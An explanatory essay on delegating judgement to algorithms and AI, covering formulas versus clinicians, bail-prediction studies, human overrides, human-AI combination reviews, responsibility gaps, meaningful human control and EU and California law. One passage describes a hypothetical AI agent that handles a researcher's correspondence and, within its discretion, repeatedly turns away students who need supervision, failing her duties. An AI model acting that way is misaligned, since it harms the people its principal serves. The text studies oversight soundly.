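These studies compared ways of combining information, which is only part of judging a case. A formula can include a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn, but someone has to notice this first. So people may be indispensable for finding out the facts of a case, even if they are rather poor at combining them. Formulas and people tied in half the studies, so the case for formulas also relies on their being cheap. Meehl once estimated that a hospital's case conference cost at least twelve times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

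A common objection is that statistics describe groups, whereas the person being judged is an individual. Grove and Meehl replied with the example of a patient who asks her surgeon how often an operation succeeds and how many people die of it. She would hardly be satisfied to hear that she was unique and that percentages didn't concern her. The reply is good, but they acknowledged that it leaves a difficulty, because every person belongs to many groups with different success rates and someone has to choose which group's rate to use.

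Grove and Meehl put the duty to delegate bluntly. They wanted their recommendations to correct what they called "unethical behavior on the part of many clinicians".

### The bail study

The most influential modern comparison concerns bail. Soon after an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The law requires the judge to base this decision on a prediction, and in New York judges were supposed to consider only whether the defendant would fail to return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used the records of 758,027 defendants who faced this decision in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a program on part of these records to estimate each defendant's probability of failing to appear, using the current charge, criminal record and age. Then they tested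 it on 110,938 defendants whose records were not used in training.

Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and 56 per cent of those released failed to appear, compared with 15 per cent of all released defendants. This alone doesn't show that the judges had made mistakes, because they might have recognized the risk and thought it didn't justify jail.

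To separate poor prediction from leniency, Kleinberg and colleagues used the fact that defendants get whichever judge happens to be working that day, so strict and lenient judges see much the same mix of cases. If strict judges differ from lenient ones only in how much risk they tolerate, the extra people they jail should be the riskiest of those the lenient judges release. The second most lenient fifth of judges could have drawn all the extra people they jailed from the riskiest 12 per cent of defendants, but only a third came from that group. Compared with the most lenient fifth, stricter judges jailed a share of defendants 13 percentage points higher and reduced failures to appear by 18.7 per cent. If they had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, they could have achieved the same reduction by raising that share only 6.3 points.

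The study's best-known figures come from a simulation in which the program's ranking replaces the judges' decisions. If the program releases the same share of defendants as the judges did, failures to appear fall by about a quarter. Alternatively, the city could jail about 42 per cent fewer people with no increase in failures to appear. It could also reduce crime somewhat and jail fewer people while lowering the share of black and Hispanic people in jail.

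The simulation faces a difficulty that the comparison of strict and lenient judges mostly avoids. Nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released. When the program released someone whom a judge had jailed, Kleinberg and colleagues therefore used the outcomes of released defendants who looked similar on paper. For example, suppose two men of thirty have the same charge and the same record. One promises to come back, and the judge releases him. The other tells her that he is leaving for Mexico that night, and she jails him. The simulation would assume that the second man, if released, would have behaved like the first.

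Kleinberg and colleagues tried fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen that the records left out, and the results broadly held up. But *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of filling in missing outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. The finding that judges rank defendants poorly is therefore more secure than the 42 per cent figure. The older studies of experts and formulas mostly ignored this problem, for example by testing predictions about job applicants only on those who were hired.

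To investigate why judges did worse despite having more information, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict what a judge would decide, then released defendants in order of their predicted likelihood of release. This program did considerably better than the real judges. It had no data on a defendant's manner or clothes, so whatever made the judges depart from their own usual practice must, on the whole, have misled them. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas could reproduce most of what each judge did in bail hearings for minor offences in Harris County, Texas, but that in some cases judges differed so much that similar defendants were treated unequally. If judges already follow a formula most of the time, replacing them with one takes away less judgement than it seems to.

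But not every program judges better than every person. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* recounts an experiment by Dressel and Farid, who gave 400 people recruited online short descriptions of real defendants and asked which of them would reoffend within two years. The participants were right 62 per cent of the time, and COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use, was right 65 per cent of the time. The participants had an easier task than a judge, because somebody had already picked out the relevant facts. Still, a three-point advantage over people recruited online is a weak reason for giving a tool authority over anyone's freedom. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) examined another risk tool in use and found that when it disagreed with judges, it tended to recommend harsher decisions. The duty to delegate, if there is one, applies only to particular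 systems that have passed a test, and the impressive results for a research program in New York don't show that a different tool bought by a county works as well.

### A doctor who overrules

Kleinberg and colleagues said that their figures were not meant to suggest letting algorithms decide, and that courts would surely use them as aids. Many people find this the obvious compromise, because the machine's accuracy combined with whatever the person notices that the machine has missed should beat either alone. Grove and Meehl rejected it. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well at dental school and the admissions committee predicts that he will do badly, the school can't both admit him and reject him, so "using both" requires a rule for what happens when the two disagree.

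Usually the person has the last word, and simple arithmetic shows what follows. Take 1,000 patients, each of whom either has a disease or doesn't. A doctor working alone gets 150 of them wrong, and a machine gets 80 wrong. Now the doctor sees the machine's answer before she gives her own. She overrules it 100 times, and she is right to do so in 30 cases and wrong in 70. Each right override removes one of the machine's errors, and each wrong one adds an error that the machine had not made:

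80 − 30 + 70 = 120.

The doctor with the machine makes 30 fewer errors than she would alone, so a hospital that compares her results before and after will correctly conclude that the system works. But the machine alone would have made 40 fewer errors than the two together. In general, if the machine makes *M* errors, and the doctor overrules it rightly *R* times and wrongly *W* times, the pair makes *M* − *R* + *W* errors. Her review therefore improves on the machine only if *R* is greater than *W*, which means she must be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it.

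That condition is harder to meet than it looks. The doctor in the example has real diagnostic skill. If she had picked 100 cases at random to overrule, she would have been right in only about eight. She overruled 30 of the machine's 80 errors, or 37.5 per cent, and 70 of its 920 correct answers, or 7.6 per cent, so whatever makes her suspicious is about five times as common when the machine is wrong as when it is right. But the machine is right eleven and a half times as often as it is wrong, so a sign of error is worth acting on only if it is more than eleven and a half times as common among the wrong answers as among the right ones. She would need a stronger sign if the machine improved. If it made only 10 errors in 1,000, the sign would have to be more than 99 times as common among the wrong answers.

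The rule treats all errors as equal, but often they aren't. Suppose all her overrides changed "healthy" to "ill", and missing the disease is five times as bad as a false alarm. Then the 30 missed cases she caught count for 150 and the 70 false alarms for 70, so her overrides do more good than harm. The hospital should then check whether it has set the machine's threshold correctly, because a machine that reported disease at a lower probability might catch many of the same patients without her.

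*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who see a risk score and a recommendation, and may ignore both. It compared each judge's decisions with the result of following the score alone at that judge's own release rate, so that leniency alone would not make a judge look less accurate. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent chose their overrides no better than at random. Among released defendants, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court appearances or rearrest by an average of 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 per cent.

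The other tenth of judges did better than the algorithm, and they are the best evidence that a person can add something. They had about as much experience as their colleagues and similar politics, but were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. When Angelova and colleagues asked all the judges what they considered in setting money bail, the better ones gave more weight than the others to mental health, drug use and what the defendant could afford, and less to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also tended to jail more low-risk defendants after another defendant in one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

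A court could in principle let its best judges overrule the algorithm and require the others to follow it. But a judge can't tell which group she is in from how confident she feels. Grove and Meehl made the same point about clinicians who thought the studies didn't apply to them, arguing that if one or two in a hundred beat the formula, anyone who claims to be among them should have kept a record of their accuracy.

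The pattern also appears outside courts. Angelova and colleagues cite work showing that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees, and that most of doctors' departures from the guidelines for patients with an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. As a counterexample, they cite evidence that doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less than other people do, perhaps because they know more.

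### What the experiments add up to

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, gathered every experiment they could find that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. They found 106, published between January 2020 and June 2023, which yielded 370 comparisons. They put accuracy, error and quality on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the usual spread between results. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but worse by 0.23 than whichever of the people or the AI did better alone. Machines generally helped people, yet on average an organisation that cared only about measured performance would have done better to use only the stronger of the two.

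The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI did better, adding a person made the result 0.54 worse than the AI's alone. One set of experiments gave people different tasks with the same kind of interface and an equally accurate AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds from pictures, the AI alone was again right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 81 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. So for every hundred bird pictures, people corrected 17 more of the AI's answers than they spoiled. For every hundred reviews, they spoiled four more than they corrected.

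Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the machine, and *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* reports a similar link among forecasters. If that is right, human review works best on tasks that people already do well without the machine.

The kind of task also mattered. Combining people with AI produced a loss of 0.27 when they had to choose between fixed options, and a gain of 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. Only 34 of the comparisons involved creating something, so the gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. A writer can keep the good sentences in a draft and replace the bad ones, whereas someone making a yes-or-no decision can only agree or disagree with the AI. Most decisions about benefits, bail and diagnosis are yes-or-no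 decisions.

All this evidence dates from before most people had used a capable language model. The same three researchers have since built a system in which AI agents search for new experiments, read them and update the analysis, now restricted to generative AI (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). The run of 26 October 2026 included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested AI alone, people with AI did worse, by 0.35, than whichever of the two did better alone. AI alone outperformed people alone on decision tasks and roughly matched them on creative tasks.

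The problem persists with newer machines, and the shortfall is if anything larger, though the two reviews cover such different experiments that the change may mean little. The newer review is also not an independent replication, because the same team ran both analyses. AI agents extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Because the review accepts only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments must have used outdated models. If newer models are better at deciding, adding a person will make the results worse on more tasks.

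In nearly all the earlier experiments, a person saw the machine's answer to the whole problem and then decided. The newer review found more hopeful results where people and AI had handled different parts of a task. These combinations did better compared both with people alone and with the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding to investigate further, because those experiments differed in other ways too, but the doctor's example shows how it could work. Suppose the machine flags the 100 cases where its confidence is lowest, and 40 of its 80 errors are among them. If the doctor decides those cases herself and gets 30 wrong, the total falls to 70, fewer than either would make alone. This works only if the machine's low confidence is a good guide to its errors and the doctor is more accurate than the machine on the flagged cases.

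### Relying too much and too little

A person working with a good machine does worse than the machine alone by wrongly rejecting its answers. Engineers and regulators often worry about automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output without looking for further evidence. That is a real danger, but it explains less of these results than one might expect. A doctor who accepted every answer from a machine with 80 errors would have 80 errors. She would add nothing, and her signature would mislead anyone who thought she had checked, but she would do better than the doctor who overruled it 100 times.

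Automation bias causes harm when the machine is poor. Suppose the same doctor uses a machine that makes 200 errors in 1,000, and is as good as before at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. She corrects 75 of its errors and wrongly changes about 61 of its correct answers, which leaves about 186 errors. That is fewer than the machine's 200 but more than the 150 she would have made without it, because the machine led her to give wrong answers in cases she would have got right alone.

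So training people to trust machines more, or less, can't be the general remedy. People need to know how often the machine they are using is right in cases like the one before them, and how often they have been right when they disagreed with it. Few workplaces record the second figure, and laws that require human oversight seldom make anyone measure it. Without it, a reviewer can't know whether she is protecting people or harming them.

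### When deference is warranted

Philosophers have a parallel debate about when to believe an expert. One view, preemptionism, is that if an authority is more reliable than you are, its verdict should replace your own reasons, because weighing them against it would only bring back your mistakes. The rival view is that the verdict is strong evidence to be added to whatever else you know. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to machines and defends the second.

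Lange worries that machines make the faults of preemption harder to see. A human expert may hesitate or give a reason that sounds wrong, while a machine may return a confident answer with no reasons. (Current language models do give reasons, although these need not be what produced the answer.) A user may also assume that the system has taken into account information it never had access to. So Lange proposes that people defer by default to a system with a proven advantage, except when the question lies outside the domain in which the system has been tested, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable person or system gives a different answer, or they have independent reasons that the system plausibly didn't take into account.

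Suppose the system gives the benefits officer a probability of 0.83 that the father lives in the home, and the mother explains on the phone that he has been staying over because their younger child is recovering from an operation. A hospital letter confirms it. The system searched payroll, tenancy and utility records, which would not show this, so the officer has good grounds for departing from its estimate. If the officer's only reason is that the mother sounded honest, that is also information the system lacked, but officers may be poor at telling who is honest.

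This is the weak point in Lange's fourth condition. Nearly every judge in Angelova and colleagues' study had information that the algorithm lacked, and most of them made worse decisions because of it. New information justifies an override only if it is strong enough to outweigh the machine's record and there is some evidence that the person can use it well. The doctor's suspicions were not strong enough. Adding these requirements makes Lange's view much stricter in practice, and hard to distinguish from preemption in routine cases. The two views still differ over the hospital letter, where Lange's seems right.

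Lange also suggests giving the new fact to the system and asking for a revised assessment. This is a good idea because it fits Grove and Meehl's finding that people are useful sources of information, which a formula then combines. An officer who can enter "staying to care for a sick child" and see how much it changes the estimate doesn't have to guess how much weight it deserves. But the system must be able to take such a fact into account, and in 2025 Lange thought that few systems met his conditions for deference at all. The closest were narrow systems for reading medical images, which hospitals had tested thoroughly and which gave doctors a way to query odd results. Lange adds that his approach would keep experts in practice, which is a separate reason for having people review machines and could justify some loss of accuracy now.

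### Where there is nothing to score against

Every comparison so far needed both sides to accept the same outcome as the one to predict. Kleinberg and colleagues chose the New York bail cases because the law there specified that outcome. They warned against treating sentencing the same way. A program might predict better than a judge whether a convicted burglar will offend again, but the judge is also considering what the burglar deserves, whether he is sorry and what will deter other people. They wrote that it would be "foolish" to conclude that better prediction of reoffending means better sentences.

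Even reoffending is less definite than it sounds, because nobody observes it directly. A program trained on arrests learns partly where the police patrol. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* describes models trained on convictions instead, so that a wrongful arrest would not count as a new crime. But this also leaves out crimes that never led to a conviction. Someone would have to choose which mistake matters more even if a program could predict both arrests and convictions perfectly.

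The fairness of a sentence is even harder to assess. Suppose a judge gives a burglar eighteen months and a machine proposes twelve. If he burgles again after his release, that is evidence about his risk but doesn't show whether either sentence was fair. A court could compare both figures with what other judges would have given, but that would only measure agreement. A machine trained on past sentences might closely match the average judge, but if judges had been too harsh on burglars for thirty years, the machine would be too harsh as well. The benefits case has partly the same problem. If officers disagree about whether four nights a week counts as living together, a system that agrees with them 95 per cent of the time has learned what officers do, but the mother may think they have been misreading the regulation.

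The duty to delegate can't apply in such cases until people agree on what an error is, because until then nobody can say which decider makes fewer errors. Accuracy still matters for the questions that have an answer, such as whether the burglar was carrying a knife or is likely to offend again. Machines could also help by showing a judge that she gives longer sentences than her colleagues for what looks like the same offence. She might reply that her burglars broke into occupied homes at night, and the court would then have to decide whether that should affect the sentence.

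## Who answers for a delegated judgement, and what is owed to the person judged?

A machine that makes half as many mistakes as a human official still makes some, and the people it misjudges may want to know who is responsible. A family whose payments are wrongly stopped by a benefits officer can complain about her, but if a machine stops them, everyone involved may be able to say truthfully that the decision was not theirs.

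Suppose a nurse asks her bank for €9,000 to replace her car, which she needs for a better-paid job at a hospital 40 kilometres away. The bank's system refuses her, so she has to turn down the job. She has never missed a payment and would have repaid the loan. The system retrains itself every month on the bank's repayment records, and last month it began to treat frequent small transfers between relatives as a sign of hidden debt. She and her mother make such transfers because she does her mother's shopping. Nobody at the bank, or at the firm that supplied the system, chose that rule or knew about it, and the system had passed all the bank's tests.

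### How a gap could open

A responsibility gap occurs when someone seems to deserve blame for a harm, but no person meets the conditions for blame. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts with how people assign blame for harm involving ordinary machines and objects. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. Similarly, when a manufacturer explains in an operating manual what a machine will do, it transfers control of the machine to the operator, and with that control, responsibility.

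Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct any error in it. A neural network stores what it has learned in a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly, so its makers can only test it on examples. If it keeps learning while in use, it has to try things that sometimes fail, so errors become part of how it works. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting.

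The full argument, with one step that Matthias left largely unargued, runs:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if she knew the relevant facts (the knowledge condition) and could freely choose between courses of action that would have made a difference (the control condition).
2. Some harms result from behaviour that a machine has learned, which its makers and operators could neither predict nor control.
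3. So it is unfair to hold any of them responsible for those harms.
4. The machine cannot be responsible in their place.
5. So nobody is responsible.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, a paper on autonomous weapons, defended the fourth step. He argued that we can hold a machine responsible only if we can punish it, and that it is hard to see how anyone could punish something that doesn't suffer. This conclusion should trouble us, he explained, because the relatives of someone killed in war are entitled to know who is responsible and what the reasons were. If nobody had an entitlement like this, a harm with no culprit would be just an accident. Matthias gave an example of such an accident, in which a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a twenty-minute signal delay. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the cost.

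Sparrow ruled out each of the people involved, and his reasoning can be applied to the nurse's case. The programmer warned the bank that the system would sometimes refuse good customers, so the bank accepted that risk. Blaming the programmer for what the system learned later would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The bank's head of lending seems a better candidate for blame, since an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible when a shell lands off target. But Sparrow thought this comparison became less fair as machines made more of the choices, and the head of lending didn't choose the rule about transfers.

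The argument makes the knowledge condition too strict. The head of lending can't know that the system will refuse this particular nurse, but he may well know that it refuses about 20 good applicants in every thousand. Matthias dismissed such knowledge, arguing that a statistic about how well most lifts perform doesn't guarantee against errors. But a brewery that knows there is glass in one bottle in a thousand can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know which bottle. The head of lending could have had staff check a sample of refusals, offered an appeal, or stopped the monthly retraining. If he knew the error rate and did none of these, he had enough knowledge and control to be responsible for the policy, even if not for the rule.

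### Replies to the argument

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that no such gap exists. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, summarises Tigard's reasoning as a dilemma. If we can trace the harm to a person, that person is responsible and there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting object of blame, then it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible, so there is still no gap.

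This would be a strange thing to tell the nurse, because it treats the refusal as bad luck, like a branch falling on her car. The bank can still reverse its refusal, and it runs the system for its own profit. So she has a claim on the bank even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

*Find the Gap* criticises both Matthias and Tigard. People routinely hold one another responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, and one justification is that this helps them become more responsible. A driver who forgets to check his mirror didn't choose to forget, but we blame him, and next time he may look. Blame might similarly lead the head of lending to inspect the next retraining more carefully. On its own, though, this justification could support blaming whoever would respond best to blame, even if they had done nothing wrong.

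Peter Königs allows that autonomous machines may create responsibility gaps, but doubts that we need to worry about them. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap that bothers nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This objection is mostly about wording, and Königs could make the same claim using a different term.

The nurse's case partly supports him. Suppose she complains on Monday, and by Friday the bank has found the rule, removed it, apologised, lent her the money and written to the other customers it affected. She would have little reason to care that nobody was to blame. But somebody had to do those things, and if nobody were obliged to do them when nobody was to blame, the bank would have less reason to look for such rules.

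Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also think philosophers have worried about the wrong thing. They argue that some of these harms are blameless, and that designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame for the rest. In their view, what matters is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable, and they call an unacceptable level of risk a control gap. A regulator could usefully ask the bank how many good customers its system may refuse. But even if refusing 20 in a thousand is acceptable, the bank may still owe something to those 20.

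Maximilian Kiener's *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022) proposes that a person can close the gap by voluntarily taking responsibility. The head of lending could declare that he will answer for whatever the system does, much as someone creates an obligation by making a promise. He would then owe the nurse an explanation. But he might not volunteer, or the volunteer the bank finds might be a junior employee with no power to change anything.

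Kiener has since helped to develop a version that doesn't depend on volunteers. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue that a person who puts an AI agent to work is answerable for harms that her role required her to guard against, even if she did nothing wrong. They mean that others can demand the reasons that justify what she did. The nurse needs someone she can fairly ask both for those reasons and to put the decision right, but Baum and colleagues treat remedies as a separate question. They hold the deployer answerable even if she had no chance to prevent the particular harm when it occurred, because she could have taken precautions earlier against that type of harm. Being answerable doesn't make her blameworthy, but she may deserve blame if she can neither justify what happened nor show that the failure was excusable.

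On this view the bank and the supplier can both be fully answerable to the nurse, because one party's responsibility does not reduce the other's. Baum and colleagues think the problem then becomes having many responsible parties, which they consider manageable. It may be less manageable for the nurse if the bank and the supplier each send her to the other. A simple remedy is to require the bank to answer to her first, since she dealt with the bank, and leave it to pursue the supplier.

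### When nobody should have to answer

Danaher argues that we should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He has in mind tragic choices, where moral claims conflict and any decision leaves something wrong. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, some doctors had to decide which patients would get a ventilator. People cope with such choices by pretending they aren't tragic, passing them to someone else, or making them and bearing the guilt. Each response has drawbacks, and passing the choice to another person only moves the burden. A machine feels no guilt, so delegating the choice to it could spare everyone that burden, but only if we don't then look for a person to blame.

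Danaher discusses the objection that a hospital's managers remain responsible because they chose to delegate. He answers that delegating a tragic choice can be blameless even when making it could not be, and that nobody should blame people for tragic choices anyway. He concedes that companies might call an ordinary decision tragic to escape responsibility. He therefore wants open discussion before anyone delegates, and suggests social insurance funds to compensate people for unexpected harms.

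The nurse's case isn't tragic in this sense. The bank had enough money to lend, she would have repaid it, and lending to her would have wronged nobody. In the ventilator case, Danaher's argument gives a good reason not to blame the doctor at the bedside. But a dead patient's family can still ask why the hospital ranked patients by expected years of life, and somebody who approved that ranking should be able to tell them. Danaher argues for sparing people blame and guilt, which is compatible with requiring them to explain.

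### Meaningful human control

If someone must be able to answer for a delegated judgement, it makes sense to design systems that allow this. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

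A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. The bank's reason for refusing people is that they are unlikely to repay. Suppose two customers make identical transfers to relatives, but one customer is hiding a debt and the other is buying her mother's groceries. If the system refuses both, it is not tracking the bank's reason in these cases. Tracing may also fail, because there may be no one who understands enough to answer for the whole. The supplier's engineers understand the model but know little about lending, while the head of lending understands lending but knows little about the model.

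Neither condition requires a person to look at each application, so an automatic lender could satisfy both. A bank could fail both even if its clerks approved every refusal by hand. The conditions therefore have an advantage over rules that only require a human somewhere in the process.

It is hard to say whose reasons count. A system might respond perfectly to the bank's wish to avoid low-profit customers and still treat the nurse unfairly. Baum and colleagues answer that the relevant reasons come from the role of the person who delegates. Their example is a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. Every meeting it declines has a sensible explanation, but over a week most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision. The agent has failed to track her duty to her students, even though no single refusal shows the problem.

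Checking every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent, so they want her to set out her purposes, limits and priorities in advance and say when the agent must consult her. She would then review what it did and revise these instructions. They acknowledge that this could become paperwork that gives an illusion of control. They conclude that people should not yet deploy a high-risk system that cannot be overseen in this way.

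### People who cannot oversee

Most actual rules simply require a person who reviews or can override the system. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required officials to keep their discretion or human involvement to be meaningful. Green found little evidence that people could provide the oversight the policies required. He concluded that the policies often legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the person in charge. His findings are supported by evidence that people [usually make a good machine's decisions worse](#) when they override it.

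He would require the agency to show, before adopting a system, that it suits the decision and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit its justification for public review.

A person who cannot effectively oversee a machine can still be blamed for what it does. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared such operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, except that the operator's blame protects the technology's reputation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, so she was partly to blame. But Uber had given her the job of watching a car that rarely required her to intervene, and had disabled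 its factory-fitted emergency braking while the computer drove.

Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, tested how the design of such a job affects how responsible the overseer feels. They analysed data from 274 people recruited online, who each watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone's flight. Each time the drone got into trouble, the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all. A simulated AI left all six actions available to some participants and greyed out all but four, two or one for others. It always left the correct action available on the first nine flights, but on the last flight every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how responsible they, the AI and its developer were.

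Participants with a single available action felt less responsible than the others, and also felt that they had known less and had less to do with the crash. Whether people had two, four or six options made no significant difference. Those with one option also chose faster and more accurately, while cutting six options to two brought no detectable improvement. So the only restriction that improved performance was the one that left people with nothing to decide. (The paper is inconsistent about the AI. Its abstract reports that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change, but its results show a difference between the groups with one and six options.)

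The participants were novices in a simulation, and feeling responsible is different from being responsible. None of the options participants had on the last flight could have prevented the crash, yet having a choice was associated with feeling more responsible. A company could exploit this by giving its overseers options that make no difference. Faas and colleagues warn against such pseudo-choices and argue that they should not satisfy legal requirements for oversight.

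### Reasons, appeals and hearings

Rules about overseers focus on the person operating the machine. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that this puts the wrong person at the centre, and that it also matters whether the person subject to the decision can understand and question it. The nurse could ask for the bank's reason for refusing her, a chance to challenge the decision, and a person to hear her case.

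A reason is useful to her only if it tells her what to dispute. If the bank says "we would have lent you the money without these transfers", she can explain about the shopping, but "your score was too low" gives her nothing specific to challenge. She then needs someone or something with the power to change the result. *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* observes that holding someone responsible makes sense only if they can hear the demand and respond to it. A language model can hold that conversation, but it can only explain the refusal unless the bank authorises it to reverse the decision.

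Appeals also avoid some of the problems with human review. Suppose the bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A reviewer who checks every refusal sees nine correct decisions for each mistake, so if she overturns one on a weak suspicion, she will usually be wrong. If 80 of the wrongly refused people appeal, along with 120 who were correctly refused, a reviewer who checks only the appeals sees one and a half correct decisions for each mistake. The applicants also bring facts that the system lacked. A moderately good reviewer can do much more good with these cases. But the 20 wrongly refused people who don't appeal get no help, and they may be the ones with the least time or confidence to complain.

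### Is there a right to a human decision?

The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) that there is no general right to have a person decide. He rejects four possible grounds for one. People are not reliably more accurate than machines. They can take part in a process and receive reasons even if a machine decides. The case for individual treatment doesn't clearly favour human officials, who also rely on generalisations and often give poor reasons. And an individual right is a clumsy way to prevent any wider harm that automation does to society. Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision.

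Calibration is a protection, but it applies to groups. A system is calibrated if, among the people to whom it gives a 10 per cent risk of default, about 10 per cent do default. If the bank refuses 1,000 applicants at that level of risk, it turns away about 900 who would have repaid. Huq can fairly reply that a human lender might turn away more. But the nurse's complaint is that the bank got a fact about her wrong, and calibration gives her no way to correct it. Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021) that people should be able to challenge such decisions. This right can be added to Huq's proposal, because a challenge need not always end with a human decision.

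In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy those who judge others should themselves be liable to judgment. A judge who sentences a burglar could one day be tried for a crime, but a machine could not, so this case for a human judge doesn't depend on accuracy. The argument is strongest for criminal trials, where the community condemns one of its members. It is weaker for loan decisions, and even in court the reversal is often theoretical, since few judges are likely to face the charges they hear.

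So the nurse has a strong claim to a reason and an effective appeal. Her claim to a human hearing is mostly practical, because a person is currently more likely than a machine to understand an unexpected explanation and have the authority to act on it. If the bank accused her of fraud, she would have a claim to a human judgement because blame requires one.

### The law in October 2026

European data protection law comes closest to a right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must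 still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The word "solely" leaves room for evasion, and the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed one form of it in December 2023. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA would not disclose how it weighted the data and said that the lender made the decision, but the lender could hardly explain a score it had not calculated. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that the law would otherwise leave people unprotected when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision. The court considered what determines the result rather than who formally decides, and the same test should apply to a benefits officer who signs 400 notices a day.

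The court added to this in February 2025, in a case that began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. It ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. An organisation might, for example, tell them how much different data would have changed the result. The nurse would then know to mention her mother's shopping.

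The European Union's AI Act instead regulates the system's design. Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness or eligibility for public benefits generally count as high-risk. These duties do not apply yet, because an amending law that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 14 also gives the nurse no right to appeal. Green's criticism will apply to it if companies can comply without showing that their overseers catch mistakes.

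In September 2026, California banned employers from firing workers by AI alone. The ban protects workers whom software would otherwise dismiss without anyone looking at their case. How much more it does will depend on how "alone" is interpreted. If a manager's signature is enough, an employer can comply by hiring someone to sign off on the software's decisions. Under a test like the one in the SCHUFA ruling, compliance would depend on how strongly the manager relied on the software.

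### What legislatures ask of agencies

Governments have long delegated judgement to bodies that know more than they do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law. Congress gives power to expert agencies even though neither it nor the courts can fully check their work, and the agencies may drift from their purpose. Caputo writes about using AI to help govern AI, but the conditions he describes also apply to the benefits agency.

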